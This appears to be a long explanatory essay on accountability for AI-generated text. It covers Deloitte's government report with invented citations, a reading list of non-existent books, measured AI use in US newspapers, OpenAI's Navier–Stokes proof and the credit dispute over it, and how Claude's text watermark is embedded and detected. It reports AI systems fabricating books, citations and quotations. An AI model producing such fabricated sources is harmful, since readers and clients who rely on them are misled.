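Deloitte sent the department a corrected version on 26 September. The Associated Press reported that this version disclosed the use of an AI system, Azure OpenAI, in writing the report. Deloitte described a narrower disclosure in its covering letter, which is in a second set of documents from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. According to the letter, the methodology sections now recorded that an AI tool the department had agreed to had helped to analyse computer code. The letter does not mention any disclosure about the citations, and the correction note at the front of the report, which Willison (2025) quotes in full, does not give AI as the cause of the errors. The disclosure Deloitte described therefore left out the use of AI that went wrong and covered only the use its client had approved.

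Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee, A$97,587, which was about 22% of the total. Senator Barbara Pocock wanted it to repay the whole fee. HRD's *Deloitte partner responsible for the AI debacle to leave the company* reports that the partner in charge is leaving the firm. By December 2025 the Department of Finance was reviewing Deloitte's place on its list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) notes that another corrected version of the report replaced the earlier one in February 2026.

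The recommendations did not change, which Deloitte and the department both presented as reassuring. To some extent it is, since the review also drew on interviews, internal documents and the code itself. But the corrections raise doubts about what the footnotes were for. Deloitte replaced all six citations of the imaginary book with the same chapter, which Crawford wrote with two other people. It replaced an imaginary article on welfare and the regulation of behaviour with a real one by the same author about the office of the Information Commissioner. If AI had garbled the details of a source that the team had read, the correct source should have been on the same subject. Rudge argued that Deloitte had used academics' work as "tokens of legitimacy" without reading it. That would also explain why the recommendations did not change, since they would never have depended on those sources.

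### How each party could rely on another

| | Reading list | Deloitte report |
|---|---|---|
| Who produced the words | Buscaglia, with AI | Deloitte's team, with AI completing citations and shortening a case summary |
| Whose name gave them authority | The Sun-Times and the Inquirer | Deloitte, and the department that published the report |
| Who could have checked | Buscaglia, King Features and the newspapers | Deloitte's team and its reviewers, and the department |
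| Who paid for the error | Buscaglia lost the work, and the Sun-Times gave up the charge for the edition | Deloitte repaid A$97,587, and the partner in charge is leaving |

Most of these people had a sensible reason not to check. A newspaper buys features partly to save its own staff the work, and a department that pays for independent assurance doesn't expect to have to check it. A freelancer can expect an editor to catch his mistakes, while the editor expects the freelancer to have looked up the books. But if everyone acts on these expectations, nobody looks anything up.

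Suppose three parties each check a list independently, and each misses one fake in five. The chance that a given fake gets past all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If only one of them checks, the chance is 20%, and if none do, every fake gets through. Readers see the same page under the same masthead in all three cases. An extra company in the chain may make a text look more respectable, but it makes the text more reliable only if it does its own check.

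Hardwig observed that a chain of people relying on each other has to end with somebody who did the inquiry. A reader who trusts the name on the front page assumes that somebody did the inquiry and that everyone in between passed the work on faithfully. Nobody had read *Tidewater*, a title on the reading list, so the chain ended with a language model's prediction of what Allende might write.

AI-generated text can also reach a reporter through a source. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, whose newspaper study appeared later in 2025, describe a Calexico Chronicle article about a grant for greener school campuses. A reporter seems to have written the article, but it contains a quotation that looks AI-generated, and the reporter probably received it that way. The quoted person may well have approved the words and can still answer for them. But readers would be mistaken to take the quotation as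 a sample of how that person talks or thinks, and the reporter could have made the same mistake.

A text's reliability depends on everyone who handled it, but readers can get an error corrected without knowing all their names. They need one party that will respond, and the publisher is the obvious choice because it is the one they can identify. The publisher can then raise the error with its suppliers, as the department did with Deloitte. The EU's AI Act puts this idea into law as "editorial responsibility". The two cases also show that naming an individual is not always necessary. The public learned Buscaglia's name within two days, whereas officials blacked out the names of the Deloitte partners in the letters they released. Deloitte still had to apologise, correct the report and return some of the money. Secrecy about the partners matters more to the next client, who may want to know who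 supervised the work.

### How much of the news AI writes

The reading list became famous because its errors were easy to see. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) examined 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. The detector Pangram classified 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and about 4% as a mixture of human and AI writing, for a total of 9.1%.

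Some of the researchers work for Pangram, so they had an interest in its doing well. But false positives can hardly explain the result. In an independent test, Pangram's false positive rate was 0.08%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 150 articles in a sample of this size, but it flagged 17,059. The label "mixed" is less informative, since it does not show whether AI polished a reporter's paragraphs or supplied the facts in them.

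Small papers used AI much more than large ones. Pangram flagged 9.3% of articles at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and only 1.7% at bigger papers. The rate was above 15% at two chains, Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, but below 1% at Hearst's newspapers, although another part of Hearst had supplied the summer supplement. AI use was highest in weather reports, which are often routine, and lower in stories about war or crime. The rate was 31% for articles in languages other than English, mostly Spanish, and 8% for those in English. Machine translation doesn't seem to be the main reason, because Pangram became less likely to flag English articles after the researchers translated them by machine.

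At the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, Pangram flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces that summer as containing AI text, compared with 0.7% of news articles. Most of the flagged authors were guest contributors, including politicians and executives, while regular columnists hardly used AI. A guest's name often matters more than the argument, since readers want to know what a senator thinks. Editors also have less control over how a senator's office drafts an article than over how a staff reporter does.

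The researchers checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven told readers about the use of AI. They also found one publication, Argonaut, that seemed to consist entirely of AI-generated articles under the names of invented reporters, so its bylines don't identify anyone who could answer questions about the articles.

Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 allowed it and two banned it. One of the policies that allow AI requires that its output "must be verified for accuracy and factuality", without specifying who must do it. The Michigan Daily, a student newspaper that bans generative AI, assigns responsibility only for punishment, by letting the section editor or the editor-in-chief fire a staff member who uses it. A policy that assigned the checking might require the features editor to find every recommended book in a library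 catalogue and initial the page before it goes to print. It would apply to pages the paper bought as well as its own, and if an error got into print, everyone would know whose check had failed.

Russell and colleagues have promised to keep a public dashboard up to date, which is useful because their figures are now more than a year old. The figures also do not cover the summer supplement, which appeared four weeks before the sample begins.

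### Invented sources before AI

People made up sources long before chatbots existed. Jayson Blair, a reporter at the New York Times, fabricated quotations and scenes until the paper exposed him in 2003. A defender of AI could therefore argue that AI is a new cause of an old problem, and that editors who did not check sources in 2025 would not have checked them in 1995 either.

The best evidence that AI also increases the number comes from another part of the newspaper study. Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human-written. They looked for what they call hallucinations, which are false or unsupported claims such as made-up quotations or wrong statistics. They found at least one in 41% of the articles labelled AI-generated and 5% of those labelled human-written, a difference too large to be explained by chance.

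Applied to the whole sample, these rates partly support both sides. AI-generated articles made up 5.2% of the total, so about 2.1% of all articles would be AI-generated and contain a hallucination. Human-written articles made up 90.9%, so about 4.5% of all articles would be human-written and contain one. Leaving aside the mixed articles, which nobody checked, AI would account for roughly a third of the articles with such errors while writing only about one in eighteen, and people would account for the other two thirds. The estimate is rough because the human rate is based on just five faulty articles. If the true human rate were 2% or 11%, AI's share would be about half or about a sixth.

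This comparison also doesn't prove that AI caused the extra errors. Papers that rely on AI tend to be small, and a small paper with few editors might print more mistakes whoever wrote the articles. Separating the two explanations would require counting errors at the same newspapers before and after they adopted AI, which Russell and colleagues did not do. Charlotin's database of court cases can't show whether AI has increased the number of fake citations by lawyers either, because it leaves out those that had other causes. So there is good reason to think that AI-written articles contain more inventions than others, but much less evidence about whether the total has risen.

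The change in cause still matters. Blair knew he was lying, and editors could hope to deter people like him by firing those they caught. But Buscaglia didn't set out to deceive anyone, and the threat of firing is less likely to deter someone who doesn't realise anything is wrong. Deloitte's errors, by its own account, came from a clerical task. A tired assistant who formats footnotes may get a date wrong but is very unlikely to invent a book, so until now firms have had little reason to recheck sources after that stage.

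However, AI fabrications are often easier to expose than a reporter's. Checking one of Blair's scenes could mean tracking down the people he claimed to have met, while anyone with a library catalogue could have checked the summer reading list in about 15 minutes.

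## The Navier–Stokes proof and the dispute over credit

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that settles the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars each. AI agents had found the proof and a computer had checked it. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that day that mathematicians were already exchanging rumours about where the proof came from. The argument since has mostly been about credit.

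### What the agents proved

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, to fluids such as water. For a fluid of constant density, they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f  and  ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure divided by the density, ν measures viscosity (internal friction), and f is any outside force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. The open question was whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always keeps moving smoothly. The alternative is a singularity, or blowup, in which the speed grows without limit within a finite time. No real fluid can do that, so a blowup would mean the equations no longer described the fluid.

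The official problem comes in four versions, and solving any one is enough. Versions A and B ask for a proof that the motion always stays smooth when no outside force acts. C and D ask for an example in which smoothness breaks down even though the force is smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D. In its example, the fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force stirs it into a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches. The vortex speeds up without limit as it shrinks, while its energy stays finite.

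Two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had pioneered the use of the outside force, f, to produce a blowup. According to Scientific American, most experts leave f out when they write the problem down because they assume it doesn't affect whether a blowup occurs. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that the pair combined infinitely many layers of flow, each well behaved, into a cascade that blows up. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. The force in each layer was smooth, but the combined force could be rough, and the prize problem requires a smooth one.

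### September 2026

The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, and Levent Alpöge, of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, took up this method about a year before the announcement. They worked together privately and used both companies' models. The dates below come from OpenAI's account and The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026).

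| Date | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Prove blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force | |
| 22 August | Verify a proof by computer and start making it readable | |
| 28 August | | Starts training a new model |
| 1 September | | Hears that someone has solved two prize problems, and sets agents to work on all the open ones |
| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI about the rumours | Asks for details and offers computing resources |
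| 5 September | | Agents find the Navier–Stokes proof |
| 6 September | Buckmaster speaks to OpenAI researchers | Finishes the computer check |
| 7 September | Buckmaster announces the pair's results and criticises OpenAI | |
| 8 September | | Publishes its proof |

OpenAI says it gave all four versions of the problem to separate groups of agents, along with some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems, blowup for the Euler equations without outside force, in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from the other prize problems, showed them the Euler solution, and used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to pass the most useful ideas from group to group. The successful group had around 10,000 agents and took 88 hours. OpenAI put the cost in the millions of dollars and, according to Live Science, estimated that a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort.

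Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard about the pair's progress and then adopted their method. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, he also asked whether the drafts the pair had put into Codex could have reached OpenAI's model. He said he did not know whether they had.

Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied it at a press briefing: "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models." OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public, and that nobody accessed their user data to solve the problem. It "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. A firmer denial, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, was that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have had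 any influence, even through training. If both statements are right, any of the pair's data used in training dated from before early July, and the model could not have learned their breakthrough from it, because that came in August.

The two sides also describe their negotiations differently. OpenAI says it believed the pair had also solved Navier–Stokes, so it offered to publish at the same time and recognise their priority in a joint announcement. It then learned that their result was about the Euler equations with an outside force, and has publicly recognised their priority on that result. Buckmaster says Bubeck twice proposed leaving Alpöge off a possible paper because he worked for Anthropic. Under journals' authorship criteria, his employer would be no reason to leave him out.

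The similarity between the methods is weaker evidence of copying than it may seem, because two teams that start from the same papers will probably produce similar proofs even if neither sees the other's work. Buckmaster and Alpöge took their method from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. Bubeck accepted that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the approaches "appear to be different". The timing is more suggestive, and OpenAI admits that the rumour prompted its effort. It says it offered to show the pair all its prompts, which could reveal what staff told the agents but not what the model had learned in training.

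No independent investigation seems to have settled the matter since. On 11 September, Terence Tao, Maryna Viazovska and 23 other Fields Medal winners signed a declaration warning that competition between AI companies could damage mathematics. By late November, *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) listed the version of Navier–Stokes without an outside force as solved too, again with substantial help from AI.

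### Four claims to the credit

If credit belongs to whoever worked out the argument, most of it goes to the model. In its account, OpenAI mentions no idea about fluids from its staff and says the later prompts drew on the agents' intermediate results. But a model has no use for credit, so in practice the company that built it benefits. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize money, but it presents the proof as evidence of how fast its models are improving.

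The staff built the model, chose the problems and made sure agents tried every version. They also recognised that the Euler result made Navier–Stokes the most promising target. Research directors get credit for similar decisions. The staff's role resembles that of a senior author who guides a postdoc, but a responsible senior author also evaluates the draft. OpenAI does not describe anyone reading the argument before the computer had checked it. The staff could also spend millions of dollars on one question. In *How Will We Judge?*, the computer scientist Fortnow (2026) wonders whether his field will reward people for good prompting and access to expensive models.

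Nobody disputes that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to prove blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. Their claim to a share in the Navier–Stokes proof depends on facts still in dispute. If OpenAI's account is accurate, the pair contributed only a rumour. The rumour was valuable, because a company has much more reason to spend millions on a famous problem after hearing that someone has solved it, but it did not supply a step in the argument. The pair also had a proof, not yet verified by computer, for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes, so they might have solved the full problem themselves before long. They would then have earned credit for their own proof, but that possibility gives them no share in OpenAI's.

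Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa have a strong claim to credit whichever side is right about September, because both teams relied heavily on their work. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, calls them the heroes of the story. Buckmaster wrote that the basic ideas were theirs and that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. But they had not found a way to keep the force smooth, which was hard enough that the problem remained open. "It would have been nice to do this ourselves," Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine. It seems fairest to credit them with the strategy and OpenAI's system with completing it. People usually ask who proved the theorem, which leaves the two of them out because it covers only the last step.

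### Where a generated proof gets its ideas

Buckmaster knew whom to credit because he had chosen to start from their papers. OpenAI's staff started from the problem statement, and the agents found the method. The announcement mentions Jean Leray, who worked on the equations in 1934, but its main text names neither Córdoba nor Martínez-Zoroa. An announcement doesn't need a full bibliography, but this one could have named both researchers, since it was detailed enough to give the number of messages the agents sent.

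A model can get an idea from a paper an agent opens while working, or from its training. The system can record which papers the agents open, and the company could publish the list. But there is normally no record linking a step in the proof to the papers behind it if the model learned the idea in training. Ideas become even harder to trace when they pass between groups of agents, because a summary may include an idea without its source. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages on Navier–Stokes, which would take a historian 7,500 hours to read at ten seconds each, or about four years of full-time work.

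Henry Yuen, a quantum computing theorist, found a debt of this kind in a proof that builds on his own work. In 2016 he studied a game for two or more cooperating players who share quantum particles but cannot talk to each other. If they play n copies of the game at once, their chance of winning all of them falls as n grows. Yuen proved that it falls at least polynomially, for example in proportion to 1/n. One of his favourite problems was whether it falls exponentially, as 1/2ⁿ does, and an OpenAI model later proved that it does. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, was pleased that the proof begins where his paper stopped. He thought that it then uses tricks that operator theorists and functional analysts probably know "in some collective fashion", but he did not know whom to credit, and he asked experts who recognised the calculations to get in touch.

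Experts can notice a missing citation because they know who did the earlier work. OpenAI took another of its proofs to a committee of five, chaired by the physicist David Gross. The proof showed that quantum Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. The write-up ran to 1,147 pages, according to *1 147 pages d'une complexité « redoutable »* (Lausson, 2026), and the committee would not release it until they had checked it, although mathematicians called for them to do so. On 25 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the proof had passed their tests but did not properly credit the earlier work it rests on.

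Both judgments came from the same review, so a proof can be correct even when its attribution is unfair to other researchers. The committee also intend to check whether the attribution in other proofs is fair, which referees seldom do explicitly. They had concluded that holding a proof back for a short, fixed period is useful, but that a group like theirs should not set that rule for itself. They therefore released the rest of OpenAI's material immediately, labelled as unassessed.

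The Navier–Stokes case had no such committee. The public learned about Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa so quickly largely because a rival team had built on the same papers and said so the night before. Mathematicians cannot count on that every time. *No. 031* (Torres, 2026) describes a volunteer project, announced by Tao in October, in which specialists add missing citations to OpenAI's write-ups and clarify the proofs. This work is useful, but it falls to other people when a company publishes proofs faster than it can trace their sources.

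### What Lean checks and what it leaves to people

Both teams had their proofs checked in Lean, a programming language for writing a theorem and its proof so precisely that a computer can verify every step. Unlike the cardiologist's patient, someone who doubts a Lean proof can download it and run the check. They need to trust only the software and the standard assumptions of mathematics, not the person or AI that wrote the proof.

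Lean can confirm only that the proof establishes the statement someone typed in. People have to check that the statement means what they think it means. If the formal version of the Navier–Stokes problem had required the outside force only to be continuous, not smooth, Lean would still accept a valid proof of it. But that proof would not solve the prize problem, because a smooth force was what Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had been missing. A reader who knows the subject can catch such a mistake by reading the definitions and the final statement, which is much less work than reading the proof.

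Checking that a formal proof uses the intended definitions is still not always easy. In early November, Douglas and colleagues were checking whether the definitions in the Yang–Mills proof matched those that physicists and mathematicians use. They found that OpenAI's theorem was initially a bit too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. Someone who only ran Lean in October would have seen it accept the proof without learning about this gap. The comparison is easier for Navier–Stokes because the Clay Institute's official description sets out what each version requires.

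A reader may also want to know why a proof works, and a Lean check does not show that. Yuen presumed that the proof about quantum games was correct, since it reportedly had a Lean version, and thought he might be able to check all the calculations in an afternoon. But he still would not know why anyone would have tried this approach, or what else it could prove. He spent about an hour asking ChatGPT such questions and got answers in a frustrating mixture of jargon from several fields. The write-up did not help much either, because it covered routine preliminaries at length and then introduced the crucial step in its fourth section as if it were obvious.

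Yuen wrote that a paper like that normally makes him suspect its authors have something to hide. A philosopher who takes good prose as a sign of expertise reasons in much the same way. With a Lean proof, bad writing is no longer a reason to doubt the result, but it still makes the result harder to use. Yuen knows the Navier–Stokes problem about as well as anyone, so most readers will get less from the write-up than he did.

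As authors, Buckmaster and Alpöge had the same difficulty. Buckmaster said the first AI-generated proof Alpöge sent him was the most horrendous he had ever read. They meant to spend longer making their three papers readable, but published early because of the rumours, and Buckmaster apologised that one of the papers was "AI slop". Readers could learn from his apology that the theorem was sound but poorly explained, which a Lean certificate could not have shown them.

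Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that formal proof supplement existing mathematical practice, with experts in each subject guiding the formal libraries. That seems right, because experts would still do the work that Lean cannot. Once Lean has accepted a proof, its author will likely have to answer mainly for whether the formal statement is the right one, where the ideas came from and what they mean, since hardly anyone will need to ask whether each step follows from the last.

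### Making authors explain their proofs

Theoretical computer scientists are trying to find out whether authors can answer such questions. The organisers of the 2027 Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), the field's leading conference, complain in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important open problems without understanding them. They expected too many papers, more of them mediocre, and speakers who could not answer basic questions about their own results.

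Nobody may be an author on more than five submissions. Authors must be human, their names are visible to reviewers, and they are fully responsible for what they submit. The organisers post every submission publicly, partly to get authors to send finished work instead of rushed drafts, and partly to let reviewers use AI without breaching confidentiality. Authors may use AI too. The original STOC call for papers exempted light copy-editing from disclosure, but the later explanation asks for full disclosure and suggests that even authors who used no AI say so in a paragraph.

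Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author appears on screen to explain the results and the ideas behind the proof. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, authors may use AI to prepare their slides but must give the talk themselves, and it should reflect their own understanding. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper because of a poor talk, without considering the paper's technical merits.

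That last rule is harsh on authors who understand a proof but present it badly. In Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), Fortnow worries that the videos will hurt people who are not native speakers of English and may add to unconscious bias. He also points out that the videos show only that at least one author understands the paper. If a paper has six authors, the other five might not understand it.

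Despite the rules, the public list from STOC has 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years and slightly more than the organisers had predicted. There might have been even more without the limit of five. If every paper has a 25-minute video, the recordings last about 694 hours, so each of the 99 committee members would have to watch about seven hours for every video to be seen once. That is manageable, and it may be the easiest way to find authors who cannot explain their own theorem.

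Universities have a similar problem when they hire. Fortnow quotes a proposal by a group of theory faculty, who want hiring committees to consider any number of works from before July 2026 but at most three from then on, chosen by the candidate. Committees would also test more thoroughly whether candidates understand those works, for instance by having them explain one at a blackboard. Fortnow approves, though he asks why it took AI to make his field put quality ahead of quantity.

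Papers from before the July 2026 cut-off count as better evidence of what their authors can do, which is reasonable but favours older candidates. Someone who finished a doctorate in 2015 can submit a decade of papers from before the cut-off, while someone who finishes in 2030 may have only the three. The blackboard test is therefore especially important for young researchers. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) also recommends that departments rely more on talks, discussion and oral examination, and less on who published what first.

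A good explanation is strong evidence of understanding, especially if the audience can interrupt. A speaker who has memorised a script may get through a recorded talk but will struggle when someone asks what happens if one assumption fails. With STOC's videos, nobody can ask such questions until the conference. The videos also stay private, so later readers of a paper have to trust that the reviewers watched the video and were satisfied.

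Being able to explain a proof is much weaker evidence of having contributed to it than of understanding it. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems. Dana Moshkovitz of the University of Texas at Austin studied the proof with colleagues and gave two whiteboard talks on it. Aaronson, in *Podcast about the Topic*, thinks she probably understands it as well as anyone does, but she learned it after OpenAI's model had found it. On 22 August, by contrast, Buckmaster and Alpöge had contributed a great deal to a verified proof but were still struggling to make it readable. A hiring committee that wants to know what a candidate contributed needs other evidence, such as drafts, prompts or a co-author's account. Fortnow expects disclosure statements to become less reliable for this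 purpose once jobs depend on them.

Explaining a proof also does not commit anyone to answering for it. Authors make that commitment to STOC when they put their names on a submission, and the video then gives some evidence that they can keep it. Moshkovitz is able to answer for the proof but has no duty to do so. If she found that OpenAI's write-up had left out an important citation, she could tell everyone at her next talk, but the company would have to correct it.

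## Claude's text watermark and what it can show

OpenAI announced that its models had found the proofs, so nobody had to work out where they came from. Most people who write with AI don't say so, and the disclosure statements that journals ask for depend on authors' honesty. Anthropic's text watermark works without the author's cooperation. It is a statistical pattern in Claude's word choices that readers cannot see but someone with a secret key can detect.

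### The announcement and the rollout

Anthropic disclosed its plan to watermark Claude's text on 10 August 2026 by updating a page in its help centre, according to PPC Land. Four days later, Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explained the method. The company was complying with the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated content, but it applied the watermark worldwide because it had no durable way to limit the watermark by region. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that the text has no visible label and that users cannot turn the watermark off.

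At first, only models launched from 2 August onwards had the watermark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* reported that AI companies had until 2 December to make older models comply. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 watermarked models, going back to Claude Opus 3, though six of the older ones may not produce the mark reliably under some settings.

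Most people cannot yet test a text for Claude's watermark, as Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*. Anthropic's detector is in private preview, and organisations must apply to use it. Those eligible include regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and some companies that must check their own Claude output. A newspaper could apply to test a feature article it had bought, but its readers could not. Anthropic says it plans to widen access.

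### How the pattern gets into the words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a separate program then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's example is the sentence "The weather today was cold and…", where "overcast" and "grey" are both likely and "sugary" is not. Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 0.6, "grey" has 0.4, and there are no other candidates. Without a watermark, the program in effect rolls a ten-sided die and writes "overcast" if the roll is 1 to 6 and "grey" otherwise.

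The watermark replaces the random numbers normally used to choose each word with numbers computed from a secret key and the last few words. These numbers look random to anyone without the key, but the same key and words always produce the same numbers, so someone who has the key can recalculate them later. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The players would notice no difference, but someone who knew the digits could recognise them from the moves afterwards.

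The computer scientist Scott Aaronson worked out a way to do this in 2022, while on leave at OpenAI. He described the idea that November in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* and gave the exact rule in a 2023 interview with the podcast AXRP. Each candidate word has a probability, p, and the secret function assigns it a number, r, between 0 and 1. The program picks the word with the largest value of r^(1/p).

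| Word | p | r | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| overcast | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.315 |
| grey | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.410 |

So the program writes "grey", although "overcast" was more probable. After different preceding words, the two would get different values of r, and the program might write "overcast" instead.

The exponent 1/p keeps the competition fair. A less probable word has a larger exponent, which shrinks its score, so it needs an r closer to 1 to win. The probability that the score of "overcast" falls below some value x is x^0.6, and for "grey" it is x^0.4. To find how often "overcast" wins, multiply the probability density of its score at x by the chance that "grey" scores less than x, and add up over all values of x:

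∫₀¹ 0.6x^(−0.4) · x^0.4 dx = 0.6

That is exactly the probability the model gave it, so someone without the key would see "overcast" as often as if the program had rolled a die.

Testing a text later doesn't require the probabilities, which the tester usually can't know without the prompt. With the key, the tester can recalculate r for every word in the text, and Aaronson's test adds up log(1/(1 − r)). In the example, "grey" contributes about 1.20. Words that a person wrote without the key contribute 1 on average, because their r is as likely to be low as high. Words that the program chose between two candidates with these probabilities would contribute about 1.49 on average, because a word with a high r is more likely to be chosen. A long run of high values is therefore evidence of the watermark, though a single word such as "grey" is not.

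### The tournament in Claude's version

OpenAI never deployed Aaronson's method. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson writes that one of the company's worries was that customers would dislike the idea and switch to a competitor. Google deployed a very similar method, SynthID-Text, in its Gemini chatbot. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, and Claude's developer, Anthropic, uses a version of it.

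SynthID-Text chooses each word by a knockout tournament. The program draws candidates at random using the model's probabilities, so a likely word may appear several times. For each round, a function of the key and the preceding words (the last four tokens in the researchers' experiments) gives each word a score of 0 or 1. The program compares the candidates in pairs, keeps the one with the higher score, and settles ties at random. A three-round tournament starts with eight candidates. Suppose the program draws "overcast" five times and "grey" three times, and the scores are as follows.

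| Round | Score of "overcast" | Score of "grey" | Pairs | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | overcast–grey, overcast–overcast, grey–overcast, overcast–grey | grey, overcast, grey, grey |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | grey–overcast, grey–grey | overcast, grey |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | overcast–grey | grey |

The program writes "grey", which scored 1, 0 and 1, an average of 0.67. The detector recalculates these scores for every word in a text. If a person wrote the text, the scores are effectively random and average about 0.5. If the tournament chose the words, the average is higher, because words with high scores tend to win.

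The researchers generally used 30 rounds. That would take more than a billion candidates for each word, so the software calculates the tournament's result without drawing them all.

A word the model would hardly ever use is unlikely to enter the tournament. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text*, an explanation from an Oxford research group, points out that a nearly certain word wins whatever its scores are, because it takes almost every place. Both effects protect the quality of the text. Dathathri and colleagues compared about 20 million Gemini responses with and without the watermark and found no significant difference in how often users gave them a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They acknowledge that the watermark makes responses to the same prompt somewhat less varied. Anthropic reports that its own tests found no effect on quality, though it has not published its settings.

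### Why long passages give stronger evidence

Suppose the watermark raises the average score only from 0.50 to 0.52, with 30 rounds per word. A 20-word message then gives the detector 600 scores to average. The average of 600 coin flips is often off from 0.50 by 0.02, about one standard deviation, so an average of 0.52 doesn't show that the message is watermarked. A 500-word passage gives 15,000 scores, which lowers the standard deviation of the average to 0.004. An average of 0.52 is then nearly five standard deviations too high, which would happen by chance less than once in a million passages. Aaronson found that a few hundred tokens were enough for a reasonable signal with his method.

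The evidence also depends on how much choice the model had. Mathematicians measure this choice as entropy, which is high when many words are about equally likely and zero when only one is possible. After "The ball rolls down the", a model is more than 99% sure of "hill", so the watermark has almost nothing to work with. Aaronson proved that the number of tokens needed grows in proportion to

(1/δ²) × log(1/α)

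where δ is the average entropy per token and α is the acceptable chance of a wrong answer. If the model has half as much choice, the tester needs four times as much text. Greater confidence costs much less. Reducing the chance of error from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand only doubles the length.

Anthropic says the watermark is sparser in factual passages because the facts can leave little choice of words. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", for example, the next word has to be "Mathematica". A paragraph of drug doses should therefore have a weaker watermark than a paragraph reassuring readers about them, which is unfortunate because a mistake in the doses would matter more.

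A tester can decide how high the average score must be to count as a detection, and so how many false positives to accept. The Blopig post warns that this calculation assumes the scores of human text behave like coin flips. Reference lists and standard descriptions of methods repeat the same phrases, which get the same scores each time, so a few phrases that happen to score high could raise the average. SynthID-Text has a way of dealing with such repetition, but the post still asks for a measured false positive rate for scientific writing. Anthropic's two explanations give no error rates, so a journal editor should ask for one before accusing anyone.

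### What a detected mark means

According to Anthropic, a mark shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point. It cannot distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this", and it "doesn't say anything about ownership or authorship". It also contains no information about the user, so a reader with a complaint about the text cannot use the mark to find out who used Claude.

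These limits follow from the method, which records only who chose the words. If a philosopher writes a paper in German and has Claude translate it, Claude chooses every English word, so the whole paper is marked even though the argument is entirely hers. If a colleague gets an argument from Claude and writes it up in his own words, his text has no watermark. When Claude only corrects the commas in a draft, it makes too few choices to leave a reliable mark.

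The translated paper would be fully marked, but its author could still have followed the rules of *PLOS Medicine*, which recommends but does not require disclosing AI translation. Blopig's author fears that editors will treat a mark as proof of undeclared ghostwriting, which would hurt people who write in a second language. Editors might reasonably use a mark to decide whom to question. Marco Buscaglia, for instance, had not told King Features that he had used AI for his summer reading list. If the list had contained a detectable mark, an editor could have questioned him before selling the list to newspapers. His answer would not have shown which of the books existed, so the editor would still have needed to check a library catalogue.

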